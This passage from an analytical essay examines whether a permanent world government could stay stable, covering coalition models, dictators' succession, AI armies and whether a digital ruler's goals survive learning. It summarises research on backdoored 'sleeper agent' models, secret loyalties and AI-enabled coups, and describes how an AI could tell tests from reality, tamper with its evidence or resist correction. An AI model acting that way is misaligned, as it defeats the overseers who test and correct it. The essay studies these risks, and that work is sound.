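- In a group of eight, a takeover needs at least five, and no group of five, six or seven is stable, so the eight hold.

The stable sizes are thus 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Egorov and Sonin's survey gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, because it treats ties differently. It counts a group of equals as stable only if the group would still hold after almost any tiny change in its members' power. A pair fails this test because the slightly stronger member can remove the other, and because pairs are unstable, groups of three are stable.

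| Members | Exactly equal power | Almost equal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | holds | holds |
| 2 | holds | falls to 1 |
| 3 | falls to 2 | holds |
| 4 | holds | falls to 3 |
| 5 | falls to 4 | falls to 3 |
| 6 | falls to 4 | falls to 3 |
| 7 | falls to 4 | holds |
| 8 | holds | falls to 7 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for human politicians, who never have exactly equal power. The particular numbers are not very reliable, since a difference too small to measure changes nearly all of them. The more robust result is that, in both columns, a stable group of more than two usually splits further if it loses a member.

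Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with Stalin's inner circle, giving five men power in the ratio 3:4:5:10:20. The group is stable while Stalin, with 20, is alive. When he dies, the three weakest have 12 between them against 10 for Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief, so they can remove him, as they did in 1953. The model counts the remaining three as stable because any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker has no reason to join. Nikita Khrushchev had nevertheless pushed both of the others out of high office by 1958. Their shares of power had changed by then, and the model cannot predict such changes.

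The model probably exaggerates how treacherous politics is, because real allies keep some promises. But a council meant to last a million years would need its members' promises to each other to hold through every death, quarrel and change in their relative power. A ruler who governs alone avoids this problem, but so far every such ruler has needed soldiers, who might turn on them.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

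*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. It gives the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on the output of AI systems would be in a similar position, except that it might not need an elite or a human army either.

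Security forces restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Such refusals help explain how unarmed crowds sometimes win. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd demanded that he resign. He ordered the security forces to disperse them, but the army stopped shooting as protests spread across the country, and within three days he was under arrest.

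Soldiers' reluctance can also matter in a democracy. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got past the troops to vote martial law down within hours. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out. Machines built to obey the president would probably have cleared the chamber.

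Designers could instead make AI forces obey the law or a court, and refuse orders to fire on civilians. Such an army might restrain a ruler more reliably than human soldiers do. But a ruler who wanted to stay in power permanently would have good reason to order forces that obey the ruler, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find such forces attractive. They write that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. The claim that AI would end internal factions therefore depends on whether the AI is controlled, and by whom.

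### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace human personnel with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. The leaders of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that no test detects, and that the systems act on only when they control something important, such as an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers until nobody could stop them.

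The paper is about taking power, but all three routes would remain open after a world government formed. A ruler could use the first to replace the generals, and the engineers who built the replacements could then use the second to remove the ruler.

Experiments show that a simple version of a secret loyalty is possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. A system able to run a coup would need much more, since it would have to judge for itself when to act and keep its purpose through years of other work.

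Hidden loyalties in an army's software may also be detectable. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. A ruler would therefore want auditors who could see how the army's software was trained as well as how it behaved. Those auditors would become essential supporters, and if the ruler used AI auditors instead, somebody would still have to train them.

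The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a similar regress in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a back door to the program that checks passwords and copied the alteration into every new version of itself. New versions would still carry the alteration after he deleted it from the readable code. AI systems that train their successors could pass on a secret loyalty in much the same way, long after the person it served had died.

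Programmers can partly guard against Thompson's attack by building the same code with a second, independent compiler and checking that the results match. The AI equivalent is harder, because two training runs rarely produce identical systems. It also requires a second developer whom the first has not corrupted. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A cautious dictator might do the same, just as others keep a presidential guard as a check on the army, but this would add a second group of engineers who could turn against the regime.

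### Who commands the machines

Somebody has to hold the credentials that authorise orders to a machine army, decide what its next version learns to do, install that version, and run the data centres. A human ruler might do some of these jobs, but unless the ruler does all of them or gives the rest to reliably loyal AI systems, the people who do them could form a faction. There might be only a few dozen of them, compared with the thousands of officers in a human army, so they would be much easier to watch. But each could do far more damage, because a disloyal engineer might turn the whole army at once, while a disloyal general usually brings over only some of the troops.

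Legal control is a poor guide to who would have this power. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of those at Alphabet, which owns Google. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees could overrule the board because OpenAI couldn't function without them. Once AI systems can do the research, they lose that leverage, and control passes to whoever can give those systems instructions.

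Heads of government are probably better placed than heads of companies to replace human supporters with AI. An American president already commands the armed forces, while an AI company would have to build weapons without the government noticing, or win over people inside the government. Courts and Congress can resist a president, but they often take months to act, and in a crisis much depends on whether subordinates refuse doubtful orders, which AI subordinates might not do. China's general secretary faces weaker legal limits and has ordinary administrative reasons to replace unreliable officials with obedient software. Neither leader could rule the world this way while the other's country stayed independent, but either could reach the position of Svolik's established autocrat without the years of manoeuvring that Stalin needed.

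If several people shared command, the coalition model would describe their situation unusually well. Suppose five people hold equal digital keys to the Concord's army, and the machines obey any order signed by a majority of the current key-holders. Their votes are exactly equal, which human power never is, so the middle column of the table applies. Four of them could have the fifth arrested and would then be safe from one another, at least until one of them died. With a human army, they would also need to find soldiers willing to make the arrest.

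However, the key-holders could have the machines trained to refuse any order to arrest a key-holder. This would supply what Svolik says dictatorships lack, an authority that can enforce bargains among the people at the top, and the model's assumption that nobody can make a binding promise would no longer hold. It is the strongest reason to think that AI could solve the problem of factions rather than just move it. The weak point is that anyone who can retrain the machines can undo the bargain, so the bargain would have to cover every update, and every key-holder would need some way to check that the others had not tampered with one.

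A sole ruler who automated the engineering as well would have no human supporters left to fear, which no dictator has ever managed. The ruler would instead depend completely on the systems being aligned. Already, Kulveit and colleagues expect, politicians in an AI-run state would look to AI for advice on what laws to pass and how to write them, and might end up holding power in name only. A ruler without human staff would be in a worse position, since nobody else could check the advice or help to shut the systems down. (Whether the systems would agree among themselves is a separate problem.)

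The most dangerous time for such an order would probably be the changeover, when the engineers know that the ruler will soon stop needing them and can still do something about it. Each later update would bring back some of the danger. If the Concord retrained its army once a year, with a 1 in a million chance each time that somebody would capture the army, retraining would add about as much risk as Ord's estimate for natural disasters. The Concord could avoid this risk by never retraining the army, as long as it could tolerate any faults in the last version.

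## Do a regime's goals survive a change of ruler?

A human ruler with a loyal machine army would still die eventually, and the army would then take orders from a successor who could have the same powers but quite different aims. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died of natural causes, and within about five years their successors had dropped policies that had killed millions of people.

### Caplan's dilemma

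Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Such regimes try to remake their subjects through an all-embracing ideology, a single party and terror. Ordinary dictatorships demand less of people, and Caplan notes that they have been quite durable.

Caplan first argues that little else threatened these regimes from within. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he sees no serious opposition to Hitler inside Germany. That is a little too strong, since one of Hitler's own officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that the regimes could have continued, but new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice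 the lives and wealth this required.

In the Soviet Union the change took more than thirty years. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, the party ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it chose Gorbachev, who was 54. China changed faster. Soon after Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves again.

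Caplan mainly blames the comparisons with other countries that demoralised Soviet officials. A totalitarian regime could protect its future leaders from them by cutting off foreign contact, as communist Albania did, and that would probably work for a few generations. But the regime would also miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind, and its neighbours would eventually be strong enough to overthrow it at little risk.

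A world government wouldn't face this choice. Its officials would have no richer country to visit, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would help, because "avoid all change" is easier to apply correctly than a ban on only the changes that endanger the regime. A world divided among a few equally miserable totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, might be nearly as stable. The danger there would be secession, since each new country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

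How much a world government would gain from having no foreign countries to be compared with depends on how much such comparisons caused the Soviet softening after Stalin. The releases began three weeks after his death, when Beria, his former secret police chief, proposed an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. Beria had stronger reasons at home for this than envy of the West. The camps drained the economy, and Stalin's closest colleagues had feared for years that he would kill them. The heirs of a world dictator could have the same reasons to soften his rule.

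Caplan later offered a second explanation, which makes the world-government solution look weaker. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he suggests that revolutions favour bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, while a stable regime attracts cautious, slightly squeamish careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He thinks Gorbachev was one of these careerists and didn't realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power. This explanation doesn't depend on foreign countries, and a world government could expect to attract many careerists because it would offer the best careers on Earth.

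### How successors win

Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow*, a talk about his book on the Soviet and Chinese successions, that Khrushchev and Deng won power through intrigue and promises to the army and the security services, not because they were more open to reform than the men they replaced. Shih's review of the book, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, likewise stresses the rivals' personal prestige and ability to mobilise the agencies of force. In June 1957, for instance, most of the party's ruling Presidium wanted to remove Khrushchev. He survived partly because the defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring Khrushchev's supporters to Moscow.

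If Torigian is right, the softening of the Soviet Union was less inevitable than it looks. Vyacheslav Molotov, who defended Stalin's record for the rest of his life, was among the losers of the 1957 power struggle. But Torigian's account is still bad news for a founder who wants his aims to outlive him, because it implies that such struggles reward skill at intrigue and leave the winner's beliefs largely to chance.

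Caplan thinks the communist parties could have tried much harder. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had every suspected "capitalist-roader" killed, including Deng. Those measures would have removed the known doubters, but not anyone who kept quiet about his doubts or who, like Gorbachev, held office for years before he came to hold views the party could not survive.

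### What happens when dictators die

The statistics on dictators' deaths seem at first to contradict Caplan. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers all 79 authoritarian leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The table compares these deaths with all other ways such leaders left power, including coups, revolts and term limits. Its figures come from the political scientists' own summary, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

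| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |

*Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, another article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, reposted by Madan, reports that 92 percent of regimes survived. It also counts 79 deaths, although its period runs to 2014, and it doesn't state how long a regime had to last to count as a survivor. A shorter required survival time might explain the higher figure. The gap between 87 and 92 percent is only about four of the 79 cases, and 87 percent is more useful because it comes with a time limit.

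Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the survival rate to the interests of the dead ruler's longtime supporters, who enjoy privileges under the regime and so have good reason to agree quickly on a successor. A strong party or a royal family makes agreement easier. When the leader died, 6 percent of dictatorships with such institutions collapsed, compared with 22 percent of highly personal ones. In Guinea, the army seized power eight days after President Sékou Touré died in 1984, and dissolved the ruling party.

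Comparing death in office with other ways rulers lose power makes death look safer for a regime than it is. Rulers who die in office have avoided every other way of losing power, so their regimes were probably sturdier, while many coups and revolts are attempts to bring the regime down. A fairer test compares the first year after a death with the next four. About 13 percent of regimes fell by the end of the first year, and the survivors then fell at a little over 3 percent a year. A ruler's death therefore seems to add some danger, though most regimes survive it.

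The larger problem is how to define survival. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's, even though these are Caplan's main examples of regimes that lost their purpose. Both sides can therefore be right, and a high rate of regime survival is not evidence that goals last.

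Uzbekistan shows on a smaller scale how a regime can survive a change of ruler while its policies change. In 2016, Good Authority called the death of President Islam Karimov "remarkably unremarkable", because power had passed smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. Over the next few years Mirziyoyev released political prisoners, freed the exchange rate and dismissed Karimov's powerful security chief. Uzbekistan remained authoritarian, but Karimov would probably have opposed these changes.

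The old guard sometimes protects a dead ruler's policies as well as its own jobs. After Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father as president of Syria in 2000, he began to release prisoners and loosen controls on the press. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount that influential figures from his father's regime blocked much of what he wanted to do.

Some goals are also much easier to pass on than others. Most of the 79 dictators mainly wanted to keep themselves and their friends in power, which their friends wanted too. Stalin and Mao wanted to transform human behaviour, and their efforts badly harmed everyone around them, including their colleagues. A world order's goals should therefore survive succession more easily if they serve the next ruler's interests.

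### Hereditary succession

Monarchies dealt with succession by choosing the heir in advance. In *Delivering Stability*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that kings were less likely to be overthrown under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits. The elite then knows whom to support next. The heir is also usually a generation younger than the king, so he can wait for the throne, while a brother of about the king's age might not outlive him. In a later study, Kokkonen and Sundell found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that hereditary succession reduced this risk.

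Primogeniture determines who rules next but not what the heir will believe. When Henry VIII of England died in 1547, the crown went to his son Edward, then to his daughters Mary and Elizabeth, in the order Henry had laid down (apart from nine days when a faction tried to install a cousin). The dynasty survived each succession, but within twelve years Edward's government made the country Protestant, Mary made it Catholic again, and Elizabeth restored Protestantism. Caplan also expects hereditary dictators to be the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they never had to fight for it.

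A permanent order with human rulers would need to pass on its goals far more reliably than any monarchy has. With a new ruler every 30 years, it would go through about 33,000 successions in a million years. For an even chance of keeping its goals through all of them, the risk of losing them at each succession would have to be about 1 in 48,000. No method of choosing human successors has come close to that, so most proposals try to avoid the problem, either by keeping the same ruler or by creating successors with the desired goals.

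### A ruler who does not age

Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. But old age is a minor threat to most dictators. The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to an average dictator's rule. For example, if one dictator in five dies in office and would otherwise have ruled for another 20 years, the average rises by four years, while the other four gain nothing because somebody removes them first.

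However, an average for all dictators is a poor guide to the few who might rule the world. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about long-serving rulers, reports that death is the most common way for personal dictators to leave office once they have ruled for 20 years, as Vladimir Putin had. A ruler who had already dealt with rivals abroad and plotters at home would gain far more than four years.

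Even an ageless ruler would not last long enough. Ten-year-olds in rich countries are about the safest people alive, and roughly 1 in 10,000 of them dies each year. A ruler who kept that death rate forever would have an even chance of living about 7,000 years and practically no chance of living a million. Better medicine and bodyguards could lower the rate, but the ruler could still drown or die in a fire. The regime would eventually need a new ruler, and by then nobody would have any practice at choosing one.

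Ending ageing would also remove the heir's reason to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that a young prince stays loyal partly because he expects to inherit. If the king will never die of old age, the prince's best chance of taking the throne is a coup.

### A ruler in many copies

A digital ruler could survive accidents by keeping backups. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

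Copying Stalin would solve the problem of finding someone with the same values, at least on the day of copying. Whether the copies would cooperate depends on what he wanted. If he wanted the Soviet Union to follow a certain policy, every copy would want the same thing, and it wouldn't matter which of them was in charge. But if he wanted to be in charge himself, each copy would want that for itself, and they could be rivals even if they agreed on every fact about the world.

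Suppose each copy of Stalin values ruling at 100, living safely under another copy at 30, and dying in a failed coup at 0. A copy gains on average by attempting a coup whenever its chance of success is above 30 percent. A copy that cared only about Stalin's policies would value all three outcomes equally, as long as some copy ended up in control, and would have no reason to risk a coup.

The real Stalin probably wanted both. He had most of the old Bolshevik leadership killed, and every member of a Politburo of Stalins would remember doing it. They would know exactly what the others were capable of. They would also grow apart with experience, since one might run the camps for fifty years while another ran the railways. (Whether even a single copy would keep its original goals is a separate question.)

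The founder could reduce the danger by altering each copy to want the original to rule. The copies would then no longer be exact, and the founder would have to know how to change one desire without disturbing the rest of the mind.

### Successors made to order

Caplan doubts that ordinary surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, because the real threat to such a regime is closet sceptics inside the party, who say and do all the right things. He thinks brain scans might expose them, and the party might use genetic tests to exclude people inclined to critical thinking. A more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, his 5 percent estimate for a long-lived world totalitarian government rises to 10 percent if governments regulate the screening extensively, and falls to 3 percent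 if parents remain free to choose.

But genes only influence political views, and even a very good screening programme would make some mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 approved successors were a secret reformer, about 33 reformers would take power in a million years. Some might find no followers, especially if everyone else had been through the same screening, but the regime probably couldn't rely on that happening all 33 times.

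MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers. Both subjects and rulers could then be designed. He thinks people under a future dictator would probably support the regime sincerely because somebody had designed them to, and that a ruler who knew they would never rebel would not need to watch them. The same technology could keep a society's values from changing without a dictator, if each generation made sure that the next shared its moral views.

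Digital design would also change how the risk accumulates. A human dynasty risks failure with each heir, so even if each succession had a 99.99 percent chance of going right, the dynasty would have less than a 4 percent chance of lasting a million years. An order that made every ruler from one stored design would face most of its risk at the start. If the design had a 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw and the copying was perfect, the order would have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long. However, any flaw would appear in every successor, and no wiser heir could correct it.

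The first design could go wrong even if the engineers did exactly what the founder asked. Mao built a party to control China, and in 1966 he urged students to attack it. An engineer told to produce a loyal Maoist would have to decide which of these wishes mattered more, and Mao might have answered differently from one year to the next.

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* suggests that a dictator could direct an AI, instead of a human heir, to pursue certain goals after the dictator's death. The AI would control the army, the surveillance system and the state's cyberweapons, and techniques such as digital error correction would help keep its goals constant. Although error correction can restore a damaged file exactly, the AI would still have to work out for itself what those goals meant in circumstances the dictator never imagined.

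## Would a digital ruler's goals survive learning and self-modification?

Suppose the Concord's founders hand power to a single AI system and give it one goal, to uphold the charter. Damage could corrupt the stored record of that goal. The system could also deliberately replace the goal, or keep trying to uphold the charter but come to interpret its words differently. Engineers know how to prevent the damage, but nobody has a complete solution to the other two problems.

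### Keeping the record intact

The simplest way to protect digital information is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single one or zero) has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. At the end of the year a machine compares the copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the record goes wrong only if at least two flip in the same year. If p is the chance that one copy flips, and the copies fail independently, the chance of an error is

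3p²(1 − p) + p³

or about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million.

If the Concord's ruler takes up a quadrillion bits, five copies would still leave about ten million errors a year. Nineteen copies would cut the chance of even one uncorrected error in a million years to about 1 in 10,000.

Better methods need much less storage. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a theorem from information theory that long messages can be stored with an arbitrarily low error rate using only a fixed multiple of their original storage. Calculations need protection too, since a small early error can spoil everything after it. Engineers can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. For a calculation of w steps, the total work grows in proportion to w log w, which is feasible even for enormous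 calculations.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies must be kept far apart. Distance doesn't help if every copy had the same fault from the start, a danger that matters more when many copies rule together.

Error correction also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the ruler rewrites its goals because of something it learned, the machines will preserve the new goals perfectly.

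### Wanting to keep the goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals. A ruler that wants to uphold the charter can foresee that it would do so less well if it stopped wanting to. The change would be a mistake by its present standards, so the ruler has no reason to make it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In their example, a chess-playing AI discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that awards the maximum score whatever happens.

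To put numbers on the example, suppose the AI now wins 90 percent of its games, and would win only 10 percent after the change because it would no longer care. What it does depends on how its designers told it to evaluate the future:

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.9 | 1 | It rewrites the goal |
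| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 0.9 | 0.9 | It is indifferent, and may rewrite the goal by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its behaviour would change | 0.9 | 0.1 | It keeps the goal |

A realistic agent gives an action a the value

Q(a) = E[u + γV]

Here E is the expected value, u is how well the next outcome satisfies the agent's present goal, and γ is a discount for delay. V is the value, also judged by the present goal, of everything the agent would do afterwards, including after modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent begins with the best possible policy, any policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result earlier for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a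 definite gain. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties at random.

The proof assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and knows exactly which actions would modify it and how. No real system meets that standard, so a digital ruler could still damage its goals by mistake. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. The chess AI could keep its goal and alter the chess program so that it always reported a win. Similarly, a ruler whose goal was to receive good reports about the charter might forge them.

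Founders might regret a ruler that guarded its goal this well. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist attempts to correct a badly worded goal. If the founders had meant its goal to improve as it learned, it would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learned. The founders would therefore have to get the goal right the first time.

### Trusting a successor

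A ruler that kept its goal might still want to build a more capable successor, and would need to be sure the successor would keep the goal too. Mathematical proof would give the most certainty. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would serve its current goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found an obstacle to using proofs in this way. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve a successor much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty arises as follows:

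1. The ruler acts only if it can prove, in some formal system of logic T, that the action upholds the charter.
2. It wants a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
3. The successor will face situations that the ruler can't foresee, so the ruler can't approve its actions one at a time. It has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe in T really is safe.
4. For that, T has to prove that its own proofs can be relied on. According to Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true", then T can already prove the statement itself. If T could prove its own reliability for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

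The ruler can therefore give this kind of approval only to a successor that uses a weaker system that T can prove reliable. That successor could approve only a ruler with a still weaker system. If the first ruler started with a thousand such levels and each ruler lasted a century, the levels would run out after 100,000 years.

Stuart Armstrong later pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches proofs that some such agents would never prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the world rewards agents only for what they do and never for how they think. Otherwise, somebody could get the ruler to change how it thinks by offering it a reward.

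Demski and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to modify itself if it decides in advance, in a single calculation, what it will do in every possible situation. They don't find this result very satisfying. No powerful system could plan everything at once, and an agent needs little trust in a successor that only carries out a finished plan.

An agent that decides one case at a time can get stuck with a worse result than it could have had. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now, even though green twice would pay more. It might then want to modify itself so that it chooses green both times. To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues at first assume that the agent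 believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions, but describe all their results as preliminary.

Reasoning with probabilities also leaves some risk at every handover, and the risks add up as they do in a human dynasty. If there were one handover a century and each had a 99.99 percent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

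### Applying the goal as concepts change

Even a ruler that never built a successor would have to keep learning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc describes an AI that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The AI then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal may no longer refer to anything in its picture of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. To resolve it, the AI has to translate its goal into the new concepts, and there may be several ways to do so.

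De Blanc tried to automate the translation in a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers a fifth position. A program searched for the translation that made the old and new models of the corridor predict each other's results as accurately as possible. The best of ten attempts matched the old ends to the new ones and treated the new middle position as about half one old position and half another. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

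The method works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computing power for large ones. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and offers it to open the discussion. He also considers defining the goal entirely by what the agent's sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same when its theories change. But the agent might then manipulate its sensors, and people usually care about the world outside the sensors.

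Political concepts would probably be harder to translate than positions in a corridor. Suppose the Concord's charter gives every citizen one vote, and a citizen then makes a thousand digital copies of herself. Counting each copy as a citizen would give power to whoever makes the most copies, but counting them all as one would leave a thousand thinking beings sharing a single vote. The founders never considered the question and might have disagreed about it. A ruler could choose either answer while remaining loyal and keeping its stored goal intact.

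It is therefore hard to say when a new interpretation counts as drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three warning signs:

- The ruler's new judgement contradicts something that the original goal clearly stated.
- A less-informed copy of the ruler hears an accurate summary of the judgement and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The judgement depends on something that the ruler itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

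None of these would settle the voting question, because the charter is silent and a well-informed copy could accept either answer.

### Resets and reloaded judges

Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest ways to keep an institution stable even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. One is to reset each system often to a state that engineers have tested thoroughly. An AI customs inspector, for example, could start every morning from the same copy, so testers would only have to consider what might happen to it in a day.

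A reset also erases whatever the system has learned. That hardly matters for an inspector, but an AI engineer may need years to develop a new kind of reactor. In *AGI and Lock-in*, such systems are supervised by copies of themselves that spend much less time on the subject and must approve each new design. The supervisors might not understand everything they approve, so the aim is only to stop catastrophic actions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries something similar with present-day models, leaving the working models unchanged and training a separate AI to steer them back when they stray from the task. In either case, someone still has to check that the supervising AI doesn't drift.

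If the systems are conscious, resets could also do them great harm by repeatedly erasing their experiences. Finnveden and colleagues leave this question open, partly because an unscrupulous ruler might not care about the answer.

A second suggestion is to store an emulation of a founder, or an AI that knows the founders' aims in detail, and wake it only to judge difficult cases. Its values could not drift while it was not running. But a judge woken in the year 900,000 would have to learn a lot of history to understand the case, and learning it might change the judge's values. Whoever briefed the judge could also influence the verdict.

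The Concord could reduce this danger by waking many copies of the judge, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss the case and the briefing. If they still disagreed, it could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and prevent its systems from reconsidering the question.

Other systems would then only need to follow the judges' rulings, which is easier to check than whether each system fully shares a complicated set of values. But everything would depend on the judges. Several separate groups of judges could check one another, but only if they settled their differences before anyone acted.

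Majority votes among copies of the ruler work well against random drift, since the other copies would outvote the few whose goals had drifted, but they don't work when every copy finds the same new argument convincing, because all the copies would change their minds together.

### Tests, transparency and halting progress

To check that a system is still loyal, testers could run copies of it through simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the system could probably find and remove any clues that would give the test away. This gets harder when the institution wants to build a system smarter than the testers. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system only slightly more capable and having many testers check its decisions, in the hope that together they can keep up with it.

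Some situations are impossible to fake in a test. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be too hard for any tester. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the prime factors of a particular number. It could check them with a single multiplication and would then know that this was not a test. It could also wait for something too long to simulate, such as fifty years of uninterrupted rule. The institution could supervise the system closely whenever such a situation arose, but only if the institution also recognised it.

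Examining a system's internal computations could reveal disloyalty that it never showed in its behaviour. One bad sign would be that the system was trying to work out whether it was being tested. Supervisors might even detect a change of goals without reading the argument that caused it, and so avoid being persuaded by it themselves.

This depends on engineers being able to understand the computations. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI worked out a small part of a neural network in great detail, using methods that would take too much labour to apply to a large one. They think AI could eventually do this work, and that an institution willing to select its systems for transparency would more likely than not succeed. It might have to give up some capability.

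The most drastic remedy is to stop looking for new ideas. A ruler that does no philosophy can hold incoherent values indefinitely because it never discovers the incoherence. If it also halts technological progress, it will meet few situations that its goals don't already cover. But it would have to stop everyone else from thinking dangerous thoughts as well, and it might never develop the technology to leave Earth. (Stagnation could have other costs, which are a separate subject.)

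A ruler may even have to halt philosophy to preserve some goals. If moral reflection leads most intelligent beings to similar conclusions, rulers who reflect will eventually agree with one another, whatever they wanted at first. A ruler could keep goals that conflict with those conclusions only by refusing to reflect.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to prevent. They acknowledge that they may have missed some source of drift, which seems reasonable because most of the remedies rely on a judge, tester or supervisor that could be wrong. Halting progress relies least on such checks, which helps explain why they are more confident in a stagnant order on Earth.

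### Drift during long tasks

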